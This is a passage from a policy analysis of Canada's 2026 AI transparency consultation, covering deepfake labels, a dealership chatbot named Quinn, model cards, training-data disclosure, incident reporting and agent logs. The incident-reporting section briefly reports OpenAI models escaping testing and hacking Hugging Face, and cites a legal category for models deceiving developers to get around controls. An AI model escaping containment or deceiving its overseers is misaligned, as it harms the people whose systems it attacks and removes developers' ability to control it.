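| Real photo altered with AI tools | Label | Depends on the alteration | Depends on the alteration and its context |
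| Song with an AI backing track | Label | Probably no label | Mark on the backing track; label only if the song counts as a deepfake |

The broad rule is simple to state but would require a great many labels. If a phone automatically reduces noise and adjusts colours, nearly every photograph it takes would carry the same label as a fabricated image of a riot. The European Commission avoids this by exempting standard editing, such as removing red-eye, correcting colours or sharpening. The exemption does not cover edits that change the meaning of the picture, such as adding a person who was not there.

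The narrow rule could fail in practice for the article, because the journalist may have missed a quotation that the AI invented. The article would then misrepresent reality, but nobody at the newspaper would know it needs a label. Under Article 50, the need for a label depends instead on the editorial process. A newspaper can omit the label if someone has reviewed the article's substance, including the facts, rather than only its grammar, and a person or company takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. The exception no longer applies if an editor approves the article and then has AI rewrite part of it.

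The exception gives newspapers a reason to check AI drafts properly, which may help readers more than a notice would. But readers who want to know whether AI wrote the first draft would not find out. Readers also cannot see the checking, so a publisher could claim to have checked an article much more thoroughly than it did.

Whether the designer's photograph needs a label depends on context. Replacing the background of a car advertisement for aesthetic reasons will usually not make the image a deepfake, provided the advertisement does not mislead customers about the car. If the designer makes the car look better than the real one, the advertiser may need a label. The Commission is stricter about substantial changes to the background of a news photograph, because readers rely on it as a record of what happened. These distinctions are sensible, but a company cannot fully automate them.

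The narrow rule probably would not cover the song, because its AI backing track is not presented as a recording of a real event. Some listeners may still want to know about the AI, perhaps because they prefer to support human musicians. ISED notes that AI-generated tracks imitating prominent musicians already reach millions of listeners on streaming platforms. Under Article 50, the company providing the music generator must mark the track even if a person sings over it. If the musician clones a famous singer's voice, the result could be a deepfake, though an evidently artistic song needs only a disclosure that does not spoil it.

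Using hidden marks and visible labels for separate purposes seems the best of these approaches. The mark keeps information for anyone who wants to check, while the label appears where people are most likely to be misled. However, this leaves some of the checking to the audience. The Commission requires AI companies to provide detection tools as well as marks, but someone scrolling through a news feed is unlikely to run each picture through a detector. Platforms could do the checking for them.

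Europe's rules place less responsibility on platforms than C-34 would. Suppose someone makes a fake picture of a flooded Toronto subway station for fun and posts it on Instagram. If Article 50 of the EU's AI Act applied, the AI company would have to mark the picture, but the person who posted it would not have to label it, because the labelling duty covers only professional use. Instagram would also have no duty under the Act to label the picture if it only hosted it. The Commission encourages platforms to preserve the marks, and a separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, lists prominent labels among the measures very large platforms may take against serious risks. Canada could combine Europe's marking requirement for AI companies with C-34's duty on platforms.

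### The chatbot called Quinn

In May 2026 a Toronto man facing a large repair bill decided to sell his car back to the dealership where he had bought it. After he inquired online, "Quinn" texted him an offer of $27,162.79. Quinn said the dealership would consider his counteroffer of $28,500 and set a time to complete the sale. A sales consultant then called to withdraw the offer, explaining that Quinn was an AI chatbot and had made a mistake. The consultant said the dealership would pay at most $20,000.

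The customer did not know during the negotiation that Quinn was a chatbot, according to The Drive, which credited CBC News with the story. The original offer exactly matched what he still owed on the car. Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026) reported the dealership's explanation that the chatbot had confused his loan balance with the dealership's purchase price. The dealership honoured the offer after he took the story to the media.

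A notice in Quinn's first message would have corrected the customer's belief that he was dealing with a person. He might then have asked a salesperson to confirm the price before making plans around it. But the notice would not have corrected the price or shown whether Quinn had authority to buy a car. Many businesses use software to give quotes that they intend to honour. A more useful message would have said that Quinn was an AI system and that a manager had to approve any offer.

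That message could also have weakened the customer's claim to the $27,162.79, because he would have known that Quinn could not make a binding offer. Canadian law has not generally let companies escape responsibility by blaming a chatbot. In 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held Air Canada to a fare rebate after its chatbot gave a passenger incorrect advice. The airline had argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", according to CBC's report, which ValueSubtracted reposted in *BMW dealership reinstated the AI offer after hearing from CBC News*. Businesses might use a disclosure notice mainly as a disclaimer, so a Canadian disclosure law could say that the notice does not by itself relieve a company of responsibility for what its chatbot promises.

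C-34 would probably not have covered Quinn, which texted this customer for one dealership. The Voluntary Code would have required a clear notice only from a company that had signed it. Under the European rules, the name "Quinn" would not have been enough to disclose that it was AI, and the Commission says that even calling a chatbot an "assistant" is too ambiguous. ISED found similar wording in use, such as "virtual assistants" and "built-in intelligence". Companies have a reason to advertise AI if they expect it to impress customers, and to stay vague if they expect criticism.

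Europe puts the duty on the provider of the AI system. If a software company sold Quinn to dealerships under its own brand, that company would have to build the notice into the product. If a dealership developed Quinn itself and ran it under its own name, the dealership would be the provider. Putting the duty on the software company makes sense because one change to the product could reach every customer. But Canada might also need to bind the dealership, at least to stop it from removing the notice or giving the chatbot a misleading human identity.

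### When people need to know

ISED describes three views on which interactions should require disclosure. Some people want to prevent deception, so they would cover systems that someone could mistake for a human. Others focus on the stakes and would cover AI involved in financial, health or employment matters. A third group prefers separate rules for each sector.

A deception rule is cheap to follow and fairly easy to enforce, since an inspector could open a chat with a dealership and check for a notice. It would cover Quinn, but not software that ranks job applications, because applicants never talk to the software and so cannot mistake it for a person. A rule based on stakes would cover the hiring software, but it would need a threshold, like C-36's test of a significant effect. A chatbot selling a $27,000 car seems to meet that test, but one selling a $40 concert ticket might not.

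These two rules can work together because they provide different information. A company could be required always to say that its chatbot is AI, and to explain more when the system affects someone's job or loan. In the discussion paper, ISED only raises the possibility that a meaningful disclosure would need to cover the system's role, its use of personal information and human oversight, and it asks what would make disclosure effective. Canadian HR Reporter's *Ottawa launches public consultations on AI transparency* reads this as setting a high bar for employers, which it may eventually do.

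Sector rules can be more precise. A health regulator knows better than ISED what patients need to hear before they describe their symptoms to a chatbot. But such rules would probably come at different times and with different wording, and businesses outside the chosen sectors would have no duty. Ontario's hiring rule helps job applicants but would not have helped Quinn's customer.

ISED warns that too many notices could cause "disclosure fatigue", in which people stop reading them. Businesses would then be paying for notices that helped nobody. This is a reason not to disclose every background use of AI, such as sorting a company's invoices, but a much weaker reason to leave out one short notice at the start of a chat.

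The Commission expects one prominent notice before the first interaction to be enough in most cases. Reminders are likely to be necessary in riskier settings, including financial or health advice and AI companions to which people may become attached. A chatbot must also disclose that it is AI when someone asks, or when the conversation suggests the person is confused. Companies cannot rely on a line in their terms and conditions or a general statement that a website uses AI.

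Article 50 exempts interactions that are obviously with AI, but the Commission reads this exemption narrowly. A coding assistant available only to professional developers may need no notice. A customer service chatbot usually will, because the general public includes children and others who may not recognise that it is AI. The duty to disclose an interaction also excludes systems that recommend videos or translate speech, since the Commission does not regard them as interacting directly with people. ISED raised both examples without saying whether either should require a notice.

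### How the European rules compare with others

Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which contains the transparency rules, began to apply on 2 August 2026, ten days after ISED opened its consultation. Global News published *Europe's new AI transparency rules are in effect. Should Canada copy them?* that week. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that an amending law in force since 27 July postponed the Act's duties on high-risk systems but left the transparency rules in place, apart from one narrow exception.

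Under the exception, AI generators on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. New generators had to comply from August. The delay did not apply to notices from chatbots or labels on deepfakes. Another law firm, Reed Smith, says nobody has to mark or label AI images, audio and video made before 2 August. Older fakes will therefore keep circulating without marks. Fines for breaking the rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

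The EU also has a voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling. The Commission published the final text in June 2026, according to IDPC's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). The code generally calls for several layers of marking, so a watermark might remain if someone strips the metadata. ISED notes that the drafters removed or simplified some early requirements after complaints about the burden on companies.

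Canada's Voluntary Code is not tied to a binding rule, whereas the European code helps companies comply with one. A company can follow the European code to show that it meets Article 50, or decline and meet the same legal duty another way. If Canada passed a short disclosure law, it could use a code the same way and update the technical details without returning to Parliament.

The guidelines also partly answer ISED's question about small businesses. A small company that builds an app on a large developer's model may rely on the developer's watermark if it meets the standard. The company must still show that it complies, and cannot claim that marking is technically infeasible just because it lacks the skill or money. The Commission does let companies consider a technique's cost, and it allows weaker marks or none in a few low-risk situations.

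ISED lists the EU, California, South Korea and China as places that require AI companies to help people identify AI-generated content. China's labelling measures require AI services to add visible labels and metadata, and platforms to check for that metadata. California's AI Transparency Act applies to generators with more than a million monthly users, which exempts most small companies but would also exempt a specialised voice-cloning tool with few customers.

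Foreign chatbot rules differ more in whom they protect. Applying ISED's examples to a dealership like the one in Toronto would have the following results.

| Jurisdiction | Which systems need a notice | Would the rule cover Quinn? |
|---|---|---|
| EU | AI systems that interact directly with people, unless this is obvious | Yes |
| South Korea | AI systems with which end-users interact | Probably |
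| Colorado and Maine | AI systems that interact with consumers | Yes |
| Utah | Mental health chatbots, and chatbots that suppliers use with consumers | Probably, depending on the conditions for notice |
| California and New York | Companion chatbots | Not under these companion laws |

Laws on companion chatbots deal with a serious risk, since users may form attachments to software over many months. But a law covering only companion chatbots would miss most of the chatbots businesses use to sell things, quote prices and handle complaints. C-34 has a similar gap because it focuses on chatbots that can simulate relationships.

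Canada could close that gap with a general duty like Europe's, but the provinces might legislate as well as Parliament. Ontario could use its power over consumer protection to require dealerships to identify their chatbots, and other provinces might choose different wording or do nothing. Under a single federal rule, a chatbot supplier could write one notice for dealerships in every province.

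## July 2026: the consultation's questions on system information, incidents and agents

In the other three areas of the consultation, ISED asked about what AI systems can do and how developers built them, what happens when they fail, and what AI agents do on people's behalf. The dealership would have needed this kind of information to know how often its chatbot, Quinn, got a price wrong, because a notice that Quinn was an AI system would not have included it. Bills C-34 and C-36 cover little in these areas. The EU and California already have binding rules on system information and incidents, and New York's take effect on 1 January 2027. Nobody has a settled method for tracking agents yet.

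### Model cards and other documents

AI companies already publish several kinds of documents about their systems, often voluntarily. A model card describes a model's capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses, so that a business can judge whether it suits a task. A system card describes how a finished product behaves, including the safeguards around the model. A safety framework describes how a developer looks for serious risks in its models and responds to any it finds. This information matters most to regulators and researchers. A training-data summary describes, usually in broad terms, where the developer got the material used to train the model.

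Buyers need to know about the product as well as the model. A general chatbot and a legal research tool can run on the same model, but the research tool may look up each case in a database while the chatbot relies on patterns in its training data. ISED notes that such design choices can give two products very different outputs and risks. A law firm that reads only the model card would learn little about how reliable the research tool is.

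The documents are hard to compare because no common standard governs what developers disclose, when, to whom or in what format. If one developer reported how often its model invents facts when answering medical questions, and another reported how often its model does so on general knowledge, a hospital could not tell from those figures which model was safer. Developers also mostly report on themselves, with little outside auditing. Model cards have become so long and technical that the public may struggle to use them.

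Some observers want a standard template, while others have argued, to ISED or elsewhere, that a rigid format would not suit such varied systems. An international standard (ISO/IEC, 2025) already sets out a taxonomy of AI transparency that could supply common headings, but two companies can run different tests under the same heading. Someone would have to specify the test before the hospital could compare the figures, and someone other than the developer would have to run it for the hospital to trust them. CAISI might do some of this work if developers gave it access.

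### Made-up cases in Canadian courts

ISED cites a review of decisions on CanLII, a public database of Canadian case law, to show what can happen when people do not understand a system's limitations. In 132 decisions from 44 courts and tribunals between January 2024 and March 2026, at least one party had relied on a court case that did not exist. In 96 of those decisions (73%), the court or tribunal found or inferred that AI had invented the case.

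Other counts use different dates and search methods. Courtready, which runs a case-checking website, found 111 such decisions up to 10 March 2026 and linked 82 to AI. It called its estimate conservative because a keyword search misses unpublished decisions and those that use other words for the problem. Law360 Canada counted 151 decisions with fictitious citations between February 2024 and June 2026. Slaw, a Canadian legal magazine, also found 28 decisions on other misuse of AI, such as an invented quotation from a real case, which looking up the citation would not catch.

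National Magazine's *The missing defendant in Canada's fictitious case law crisis* reports that courts have directed parties to disclose their use of AI, and have fined lawyers who submit fake cases or ordered them to pay costs, but that the problem is getting worse. Some of the increase presumably reflects wider use of AI, so the disclosure directions may still have helped.

These cases are a weak argument for longer model cards aimed at the public. Chatbots typically already carry a disclaimer about mistakes, and someone preparing for a hearing without a lawyer is unlikely to read a technical document on a developer's website. They would be more likely to notice a warning beside each citation the chatbot had not looked up. Detailed disclosure would help professional buyers and auditors most. A law firm choosing a research tool, for example, could use a measured rate of invented citations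 to compare products.

### The dispute over training data

Developers disclose less about training data than about almost anything else. Some publish high-level descriptions, but ISED says that detailed disclosure is rare and that there is no widely adopted standard for documenting where the data came from. Individuals may want to know whether a developer used their personal information, auditors may need to check the data for bias, and businesses may need to know whether a model was trained on material relevant to their field.

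The sharpest dispute is over copyright. The Senate committee heard in May that creators want to know whether developers have used their work. Developers object that a detailed account could expose commercially sensitive methods. ISED asked how the government should balance these interests but proposed no answer.

Copyright holders do not always need the information that developers want to keep secret. A competitor would gain most from knowing how a developer filtered its training data and how much of each kind it used, while a novelist mainly needs to know whether the data included her book. A rule could require developers to tell her that without disclosing their filtering methods or the proportions of their data.

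The summaries that the EU requires from developers of general-purpose models follow a template from the European AI Office. Developers must list, among other things, the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content scraped from them, with a lighter requirement for small companies. A newspaper could learn that a developer had copied its website, but a novelist whose book was one of thousands in a large collection might learn only the collection's name.

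A search tool would serve her better. She could enter a title and find out whether the developer had a matching text, without seeing the rest of the dataset. The tool would make mistakes, since a dataset might contain an excerpt or a badly scanned copy. It would also require records that some developers may not have kept. Developers would have a reason to resist besides trade secrets, because a confirmed match would be useful evidence in a copyright case.

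Canada could adapt how California's frontier AI law handles trade secrets. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), developers may remove trade secrets from the safety documents they publish, but must generally describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. If Canada applied this rule to training data, a regulator could later check whether a company had withheld a real trade secret or only a source that would embarrass it.

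### What an incident-reporting rule must decide

When an AI system fails, outsiders often learn of it only through the news. Two public trackers collect such cases. Editors at the AI Incident Database review reports that people submit. The OECD's monitor uses language models to sort news articles, so it covers more events with less checking. Neither can list an incident that nobody has made public. Canada's Voluntary Code recommends that developers keep their own database of incidents, but they do not have to show it to anyone.

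A mandatory reporting rule first needs a definition of an incident. ISED includes both malfunctions, such as a facial recognition system that matches the wrong person, and deliberate attacks on AI systems. The government would have to decide whether a dangerous flaw counts as an incident if no one has exploited it yet. It would also need a threshold for reporting, because serious cases would be hard to find if every wrong answer from a chatbot had to be reported.

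California set a very high threshold for incidents. Under its law, theft of a model or loss of control over it counts only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. The law also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over US$1 billion in damage in a single incident. The remaining category requires no injury but applies only when a model deceives its own developer to get around controls in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

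That definition did not cover a serious incident soon afterward, in which OpenAI's models escaped from testing and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law, SB 53, did not apply, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind it, considered this a mistake. OpenAI, which had earlier opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026).

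A Canadian rule that copied the definition would miss even more. It would leave out biased hiring tools, as the 2023 amendments to AIDA might have. The Tumbler Ridge shooting would not have met the 50-person test even if the law had covered violence by a user. A Canadian rule would need a lower threshold to be much use outside catastrophes, perhaps one that covers any death or serious injury, as well as large financial losses.

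Who should report is easier to settle. The deployer usually notices a problem first, but the developer may be the only one who can find the cause and fix it for every customer. If Quinn misread loan balances at one dealership, its supplier would need to know in case Quinn was making the same mistake at others. Both companies could have a duty to report, with the deployer informing the developer as well as the authority.

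Choosing who should receive incident reports is harder because Canada already has regulators for medical devices, consumer products and transport. A hospital should not have to work out whether a faulty diagnostic tool is a medical problem or an AI problem before reporting it. But if every report stays within its sector, nobody may notice that the same model has failed in a hospital and a bank. The existing regulators could keep receiving reports and forward those involving AI to one central body.

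### Confidential reports in aviation

Companies also have a strong reason not to report incidents, since a plaintiff or regulator might use the report against them. ISED cites aviation as an example of how to address this. The industry has a long-standing system of voluntary, confidential reporting that shields participants from most liability. The reports give airlines and others shared data, which has helped them act on dangers before they cause an accident.

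Aviation combines voluntary reports with mandatory ones. ISED also lists aircraft accidents and incidents among the events that companies in Canada must already report. The two systems collect different information. A crash is hard to hide, but if a pilot nearly lands on the wrong runway and corrects in time, only the crew may know. Confidentiality gives them a reason to report it. For AI, the closest equivalent would be a duty to report serious harm, with protected reports for near misses.

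The comparison has limits. Many airlines fly the same aircraft, so a lesson from one usually helps the others, and removing an airline's name from a report can conceal its identity. Only a few companies develop the most advanced AI models, and they compete closely. If one of them reported a new model's unusual failure, readers might recognize the company even with its name removed.

Protection from liability could also go too far. The families suing OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge would have good reason to object if the company could have defeated their claims by filing a confidential report. A narrower protection would stop plaintiffs from using the report as evidence but let them prove the same facts from emails, logs and testimony. This would encourage some reporting, but less than full immunity would.

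### Who would have learned of the Copilot flaw

In January 2025, security researchers found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that many Canadian organisations use. The flaw could have exposed their internal documents to an attacker. The researchers reported it to Microsoft, which fixed it, and the public learned of it that June. Cybersecurity researchers normally keep a flaw quiet until customers are safe.

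Other reporting rules would have informed different people, as a comparison shows. The 15-day limits are borrowed from California's law for illustration.

| Reporting rule | Who would have known before the fix | When the public would have known |
|---|---|---|
| None, as happened | The researchers and Microsoft | June 2025 |
| Public report within 15 days | Potentially everyone, including attackers | By mid-February 2025 |
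| Confidential report to a regulator within 15 days | The researchers, Microsoft and the regulator | June 2025, if the regulator waited for the fix |
| Voluntary, no-fault report | The researchers, Microsoft and, if Microsoft took part, the body running the scheme | June 2025, with lessons for other companies perhaps sooner |
| Report only after serious harm | The researchers and Microsoft | June 2025 |

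Immediate public disclosure would have been the worst choice, because attackers could have acted before Microsoft finished the repair. But the actual process left organisations using Copilot unable, for about five months, to decide whether to limit its access to their most sensitive files. Microsoft also did not have to tell any regulator how long the repair was taking.

A confidential report would have let someone outside Microsoft ask that question. The regulator could have warned hospitals or banks privately if the fix was slow, and required public disclosure afterwards. It would then have held a list of unrepaired flaws that attackers would want to steal, so it would have needed good security. A duty that applied only after serious harm would not have covered this case, since ISED describes a vulnerability that researchers found, not a known theft of documents. Bill C-8's duty on critical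 cyber systems also concerns incidents, so it probably would not have applied to the flaw alone.

### Logs, credentials and handoffs for AI agents

AI agents make incidents harder to trace because one task can pass through several companies' software. ISED gives examples of agents that shop, send emails and schedule meetings for consumers, and others that write code or issue refunds for businesses. These systems have become easier to build because of open technical standards such as the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent protocol, which lets agents work together.

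Some of ISED's product examples were already out of date. ISED describes Operator as a current ChatGPT feature, but OpenAI folded it into a newer product, ChatGPT agent, in July 2025, a year before the consultation. Microsoft moved its AutoGen developer software into maintenance in October 2025 and began directing developers to a successor. These errors barely weaken ISED's argument, but they are a good reason for the law to define agents by what they can do rather than by naming products.

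The law firm Miller Thomson (2026) summarised the need as reliable records of what an agent did, when it acted and under whose authority. Three kinds of record could help:

- An activity log lists the instructions an agent received, the tools it used, what it sent to each one and what came back, with the time of each step.
- An identity credential lets a website verify that it is dealing with an agent and who operates it.
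- A handoff record shows what one agent asked another to do, with what permission, and what the second agent returned.

Companies already sell software that keeps activity logs. The OpenTelemetry project is developing a common format for them, and Anthropic lets organisations use it to monitor Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. ISED says work on detailed logs and credentials is not yet mature. Free software such as OpenClaw adds another difficulty, because people can run an agent themselves, with no company keeping records for them.

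ISED's main example is a consumer who tells an agent to buy a household item every month without asking for approval each time. The agent orders twelve packages instead of one package of twelve. The credit card statement shows the amount charged, and the shop's records show an order for twelve packages, but neither shows why the agent made the mistake.

To find out who erred, the consumer would have to compare records from different points in the transaction.

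| What the records show | Who probably erred |
|---|---|
| The consumer asked for "one 12-pack"; the agent ordered twelve | The agent |
| The consumer wrote only "order 12" | Unclear, though the agent could have asked |
| The agent ordered one package; the shop sent and charged for twelve | The shop |
| A shopping agent requested one 12-pack; a separate payment agent ordered twelve | The payment agent |

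In ISED's version, the agent misinterpreted the instruction, so the activity log would show the mistake if it kept the consumer's exact words next to the order. The handoff record matters only if a second agent was involved. An identity credential would not reveal the mistake, but the shop could use it to find out whom to contact, and the shop could ask for confirmation when an agent placed an unusually large order.

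Proof that the agent made a mistake does not establish whether its operator or its developer should pay. The model may have misread a clear request, or the operator may have connected it to a shopping tool that did not distinguish packages from single items. Finding out which happened would require the operator's instructions to the model and the tool's settings, which the consumer would not normally see.

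The consumer also needs access to the log. The company running the agent would usually hold it, and ISED notes that some businesses say users are responsible when agents do not behave as directed. Those businesses have little reason to hand over evidence against themselves. A useful rule would give users a copy on request and require companies to keep logs long enough for users to notice a charge on a monthly statement. Since the logs may contain emails and purchase histories, keeping them forever would create a privacy problem.

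Canada could require this much before the technical standards are settled. Requiring a single format for agent credentials would be more premature, since websites and developers have not agreed on one. Neither measure would prevent the extra order, but a spending limit or a request for approval when an order was twelve times the usual size probably would.

ISED expects existing consumer protection and civil liability law to apply when agents malfunction, and points to a 2024 EU directive that extends liability for defective products to software. The directive presumes a product is defective only in certain situations, such as when a company fails to disclose relevant evidence as required. ISED overstates this by saying that products are presumed defective unless the provider proves otherwise. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the directive into national law. It gives companies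 a reason to keep good logs, but it covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so it probably would not help someone who had simply bought too many packages.

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI advises organisations to limit an agent's risks before using it, keep people accountable for it, apply technical controls and help users act responsibly. A business in Toronto could follow the framework today, but its customers could not assume that it had, because the framework is voluntary.

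### Foreign rules on developers and incidents

The EU, California and New York decide which advanced models to regulate partly by the number of operations used to train them. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The California and New York thresholds are ten times as high, at 10^26. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore face the EU's strictest duties but would not be covered by either state's frontier law.

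| Jurisdiction | Who must report incidents | Deadline | Maximum penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Without undue delay | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | In force; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| California | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | US$1 million per violation | In force |
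| New York | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | 72 hours, or 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | US$1 million, then US$3 million for each later violation | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Singapore, on agents | Nobody | None | None | Voluntary guidance |

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models sets more exact reporting deadlines for companies that sign it. They range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, through five days for serious cybersecurity breaches, to 15 days for some other serious harms. The cybersecurity category is much closer to what happened at Hugging Face than California's definition is. In the EU, providers of general-purpose models must also tell businesses that build on their models about the models' capabilities and limitations, whether or not the models pose systemic risk.

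California requires every frontier developer to publish a report when it releases a new model. The report need only give the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any restrictions on use and a way to contact the company. Developers with annual revenue above US$500 million must also summarise their catastrophic-risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. Because the state can penalise them for breaking the commitments in that framework, they have a reason to commit to less.

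New York copied much of this. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Polk (2026). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires the framework to describe "in detail" how a developer handles risks. It also requires large developers to register with a new state office and help pay for it. The penalties in the table apply only to large developers. A smaller company that trained a model above the threshold would have to report an incident, but the act sets no such penalty for failing to report.

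The American maximum penalties are small for large developers. For a developer with revenue of US$10 billion, the maximum for a first violation in New York is 0.01% of revenue, compared with 3% in the EU. Bill C-34 would set the same percentage as the EU for violations by chatbot operators, so Canada has already shown it is willing to consider larger penalties.

Both states were still building up enforcement in late 2026. New York's AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). By November it had opened registration, and the state's attorney general had announced a separate AI enforcement unit (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). On 18 November, California announced its next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight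 (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, which *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) compares with the other two. A Canadian bill modelled on any of these laws as they stood in July could be out of date before Parliament voted on it.

Canada cannot count on seeing the reports that developers file in the United States. California and New York exempt incident reports from public-records requests. California plans to publish anonymised totals each year from 2027, and New York from 2028. California's law lets officials pass reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments. New York's office may share them with "other governmental entities", a term that might not cover Canadian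 ones. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states share reports securely through an existing platform for financial regulators.

Ottawa could ask developers directly for a copy of any report they file abroad about a model available in Canada. New York has a similar rule. If its office accepts a federal reporting standard in place of its own, developers who use that standard must send the office a copy of each report when they file it. A Canadian version would cost companies very little, but Ottawa would learn only of incidents serious enough to meet another government's definition. Canada would still have to write its own rule for the rest.

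## July to October 2026: what respondents asked for

At least three respondents published their recommendations as the consultation closed or soon afterwards: Geist, the University of Ottawa law professor; OpenMedia (2026), a Vancouver digital rights group; and the Canadian Bar Association (CBA), whose position appears in CBA National Magazine's *Advancing AI transparency* (2026). All three want more disclosure about AI, but they disagree about what a new law should require and whether disclosure is enough.

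These three submissions are not a representative sample of all responses. The Government of Canada invited anyone interested to respond, so respondents selected themselves, and organisations with lawyers or policy staff are more likely to publish their responses. None of the three represents AI developers, publishers, unions or Indigenous organisations. ISED does not appear to have released the total number of responses.

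A total would be a poor measure of public opinion anyway, because people could answer the survey anonymously. OpenMedia's *AI is Coming for Canada’s Democracy* raised this problem with the 2025 strategy consultation, whose 11,300 respondents did not have to give a name, an email address or a Canadian address, so nobody could confirm that they were all Canadian or all human.

Other groups have set out their views on AI law elsewhere. The International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group (ICLMG), a coalition of 45 organisations, wrote its *People's Consultation on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) for the rival consultation that critics of the government had organised. The Canadian Chamber of Commerce (2024) and the AI developer Cohere both wrote to MPs about AIDA on 1 March 2024, Cohere in its *Submission to the Committee for Study of AIDA* (2024). Those letters concerned a broad bill with audits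 and large fines, so they are a poor guide to what business would accept in a law limited to disclosure.

### Geist's AI Transparency Act

Geist first put his proposal to the House of Commons industry committee in March 2026, appearing beside Yoshua Bengio, and repeated it to a Senate committee in April. In his September submission he called transparency "the most practical and broadly supported foundation for AI regulation". His AI Transparency Act would have three pillars:

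- AI companies would publish their policies on user safety, including when they go beyond flagging content or banning an account;
- developers would disclose which works they had included in their language models;
- companies would report every year on demands from governments and police that target users or content.

The first pillar responds to the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Geist (2026) told senators in *Addressing the AI Policy Challenge* that a minister should not need to meet executives to learn when a company bans users or reports them to the police.

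Bill C-34 would require large chatbot operators to publish similar information in their digital safety plans, but only after cabinet had set the user thresholds and appointed a regulator. A duty only to publish a policy could start sooner. Geist also objected to regulating chatbots through online safety law at all. In *Setting Canada's AI Policy Priorities* (2026), he pointed out that the earlier Online Harms Act exempted private messages and did not require services to monitor users proactively. He thought that covering chatbots would severely weaken those protections. His concern is reasonable, but OpenAI was already scanning accounts without any Canadian law requiring it, so its users had already lost some of that privacy.

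A company could publish a bad policy, such as one with a very high threshold for calling the police, and still comply fully with the act. It could also write the policy so vaguely that nobody could tell when it applied, but a precise policy might show dangerous users what to avoid saying. Geist prefers transparency to a duty to report users to the police. Transparency leaves the decision to report with the company, while Premier David Eby's proposal for a national reporting threshold would remove some of the company's discretion.

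The second pillar is Geist's alternative to changing copyright law. Creators would learn whether a developer had used their work and could then ask for its removal. He told senators that few of the lawsuits over training data had led to liability, and that courts had suggested training often falls within fair use or fair dealing, the exceptions that allow some copying without permission. He would leave licensing to the market, arguing that if Canada required licences, AI development would move elsewhere and developers would leave Canadian works out of their models. He compared this with a law meant to support Canadian news sources on social media, which led to fewer of them there. Meta blocked news in Canada in 2023 instead of paying publishers under that law.

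That comparison also raises problems for Geist's own proposal. Each time an author withdraws a Canadian novel, the training data contains a little less Canadian culture, which is the outcome Geist wants to avoid. Disclosing individual works would also go further than the summaries the European Union requires, so Canada could become an outlier on disclosure instead of licensing. A list should cost developers much less than licences for everything on it, so they would have less reason to leave, but Geist would still have to show that the cost was low enough to keep them from leaving.

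An opt-out would also come late for many authors. Deleting a book from a dataset does not remove what a model has already learned from it, so the opt-out might not take effect until the developer's next model.

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) compares training-data disclosure laws with nutrition labels and argues that current policies fall short of their own goals. One example is California's AB 2013, which requires developers to post high-level summaries of their datasets. Geist's proposal suits its purpose better because it starts from the works, but it would be harder to carry out.

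Geist's third pillar, demands from governments and police, falls outside ISED's five areas. People tell chatbots about their health, debts and marriages, and the police may want to read those conversations. C-34's safety plans would include the number of times a chatbot operator notified the police, while Geist's annual reports would give the number of demands the operator received from governments and police. Google and other large technology companies have published such reports for years, so this is probably the easiest of his three ideas to carry out. The totals would not show whether the demands were justified, but a sudden rise would give MPs a reason to ask whether they were.

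Geist leaves another problem to privacy law. AI systems can combine harmless pieces of information to identify someone or work out something private about them. A job title, a neighbourhood and a running schedule might be enough. He told senators that this may matter more than the data used in training, and he suggested "inference auditing", which would examine what a system can work out about people, something a complete list of training documents would not show.

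### When to tell people about AI

The CBA's privacy and intellectual property sections prepared its recommendations. They would require disclosure when people would reasonably take AI-generated or AI-altered content as authentic, but not merely because someone had used AI to make it. They would also exempt uses of AI that do not change what the content represents. For example, a photographer could sharpen a picture of a flooded street with AI and post it without a label, but would need one if they had used AI to add the flood. The CBA also prefers several tiers of label to a single "contains AI" tag, which would treat both pictures alike.

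The House of Commons heritage committee proposed a simpler rule in a report earlier in the year. It called for clear, visible and standardised labels on AI-generated content in all relevant sectors, including digital platforms and broadcasting, according to Narcity's *AI content should be labelled* (2026). The public could learn this rule quickly, and an inspector could enforce it without deciding what a reasonable viewer would believe. The rule would also require labels on far more content, including content that misleads nobody.

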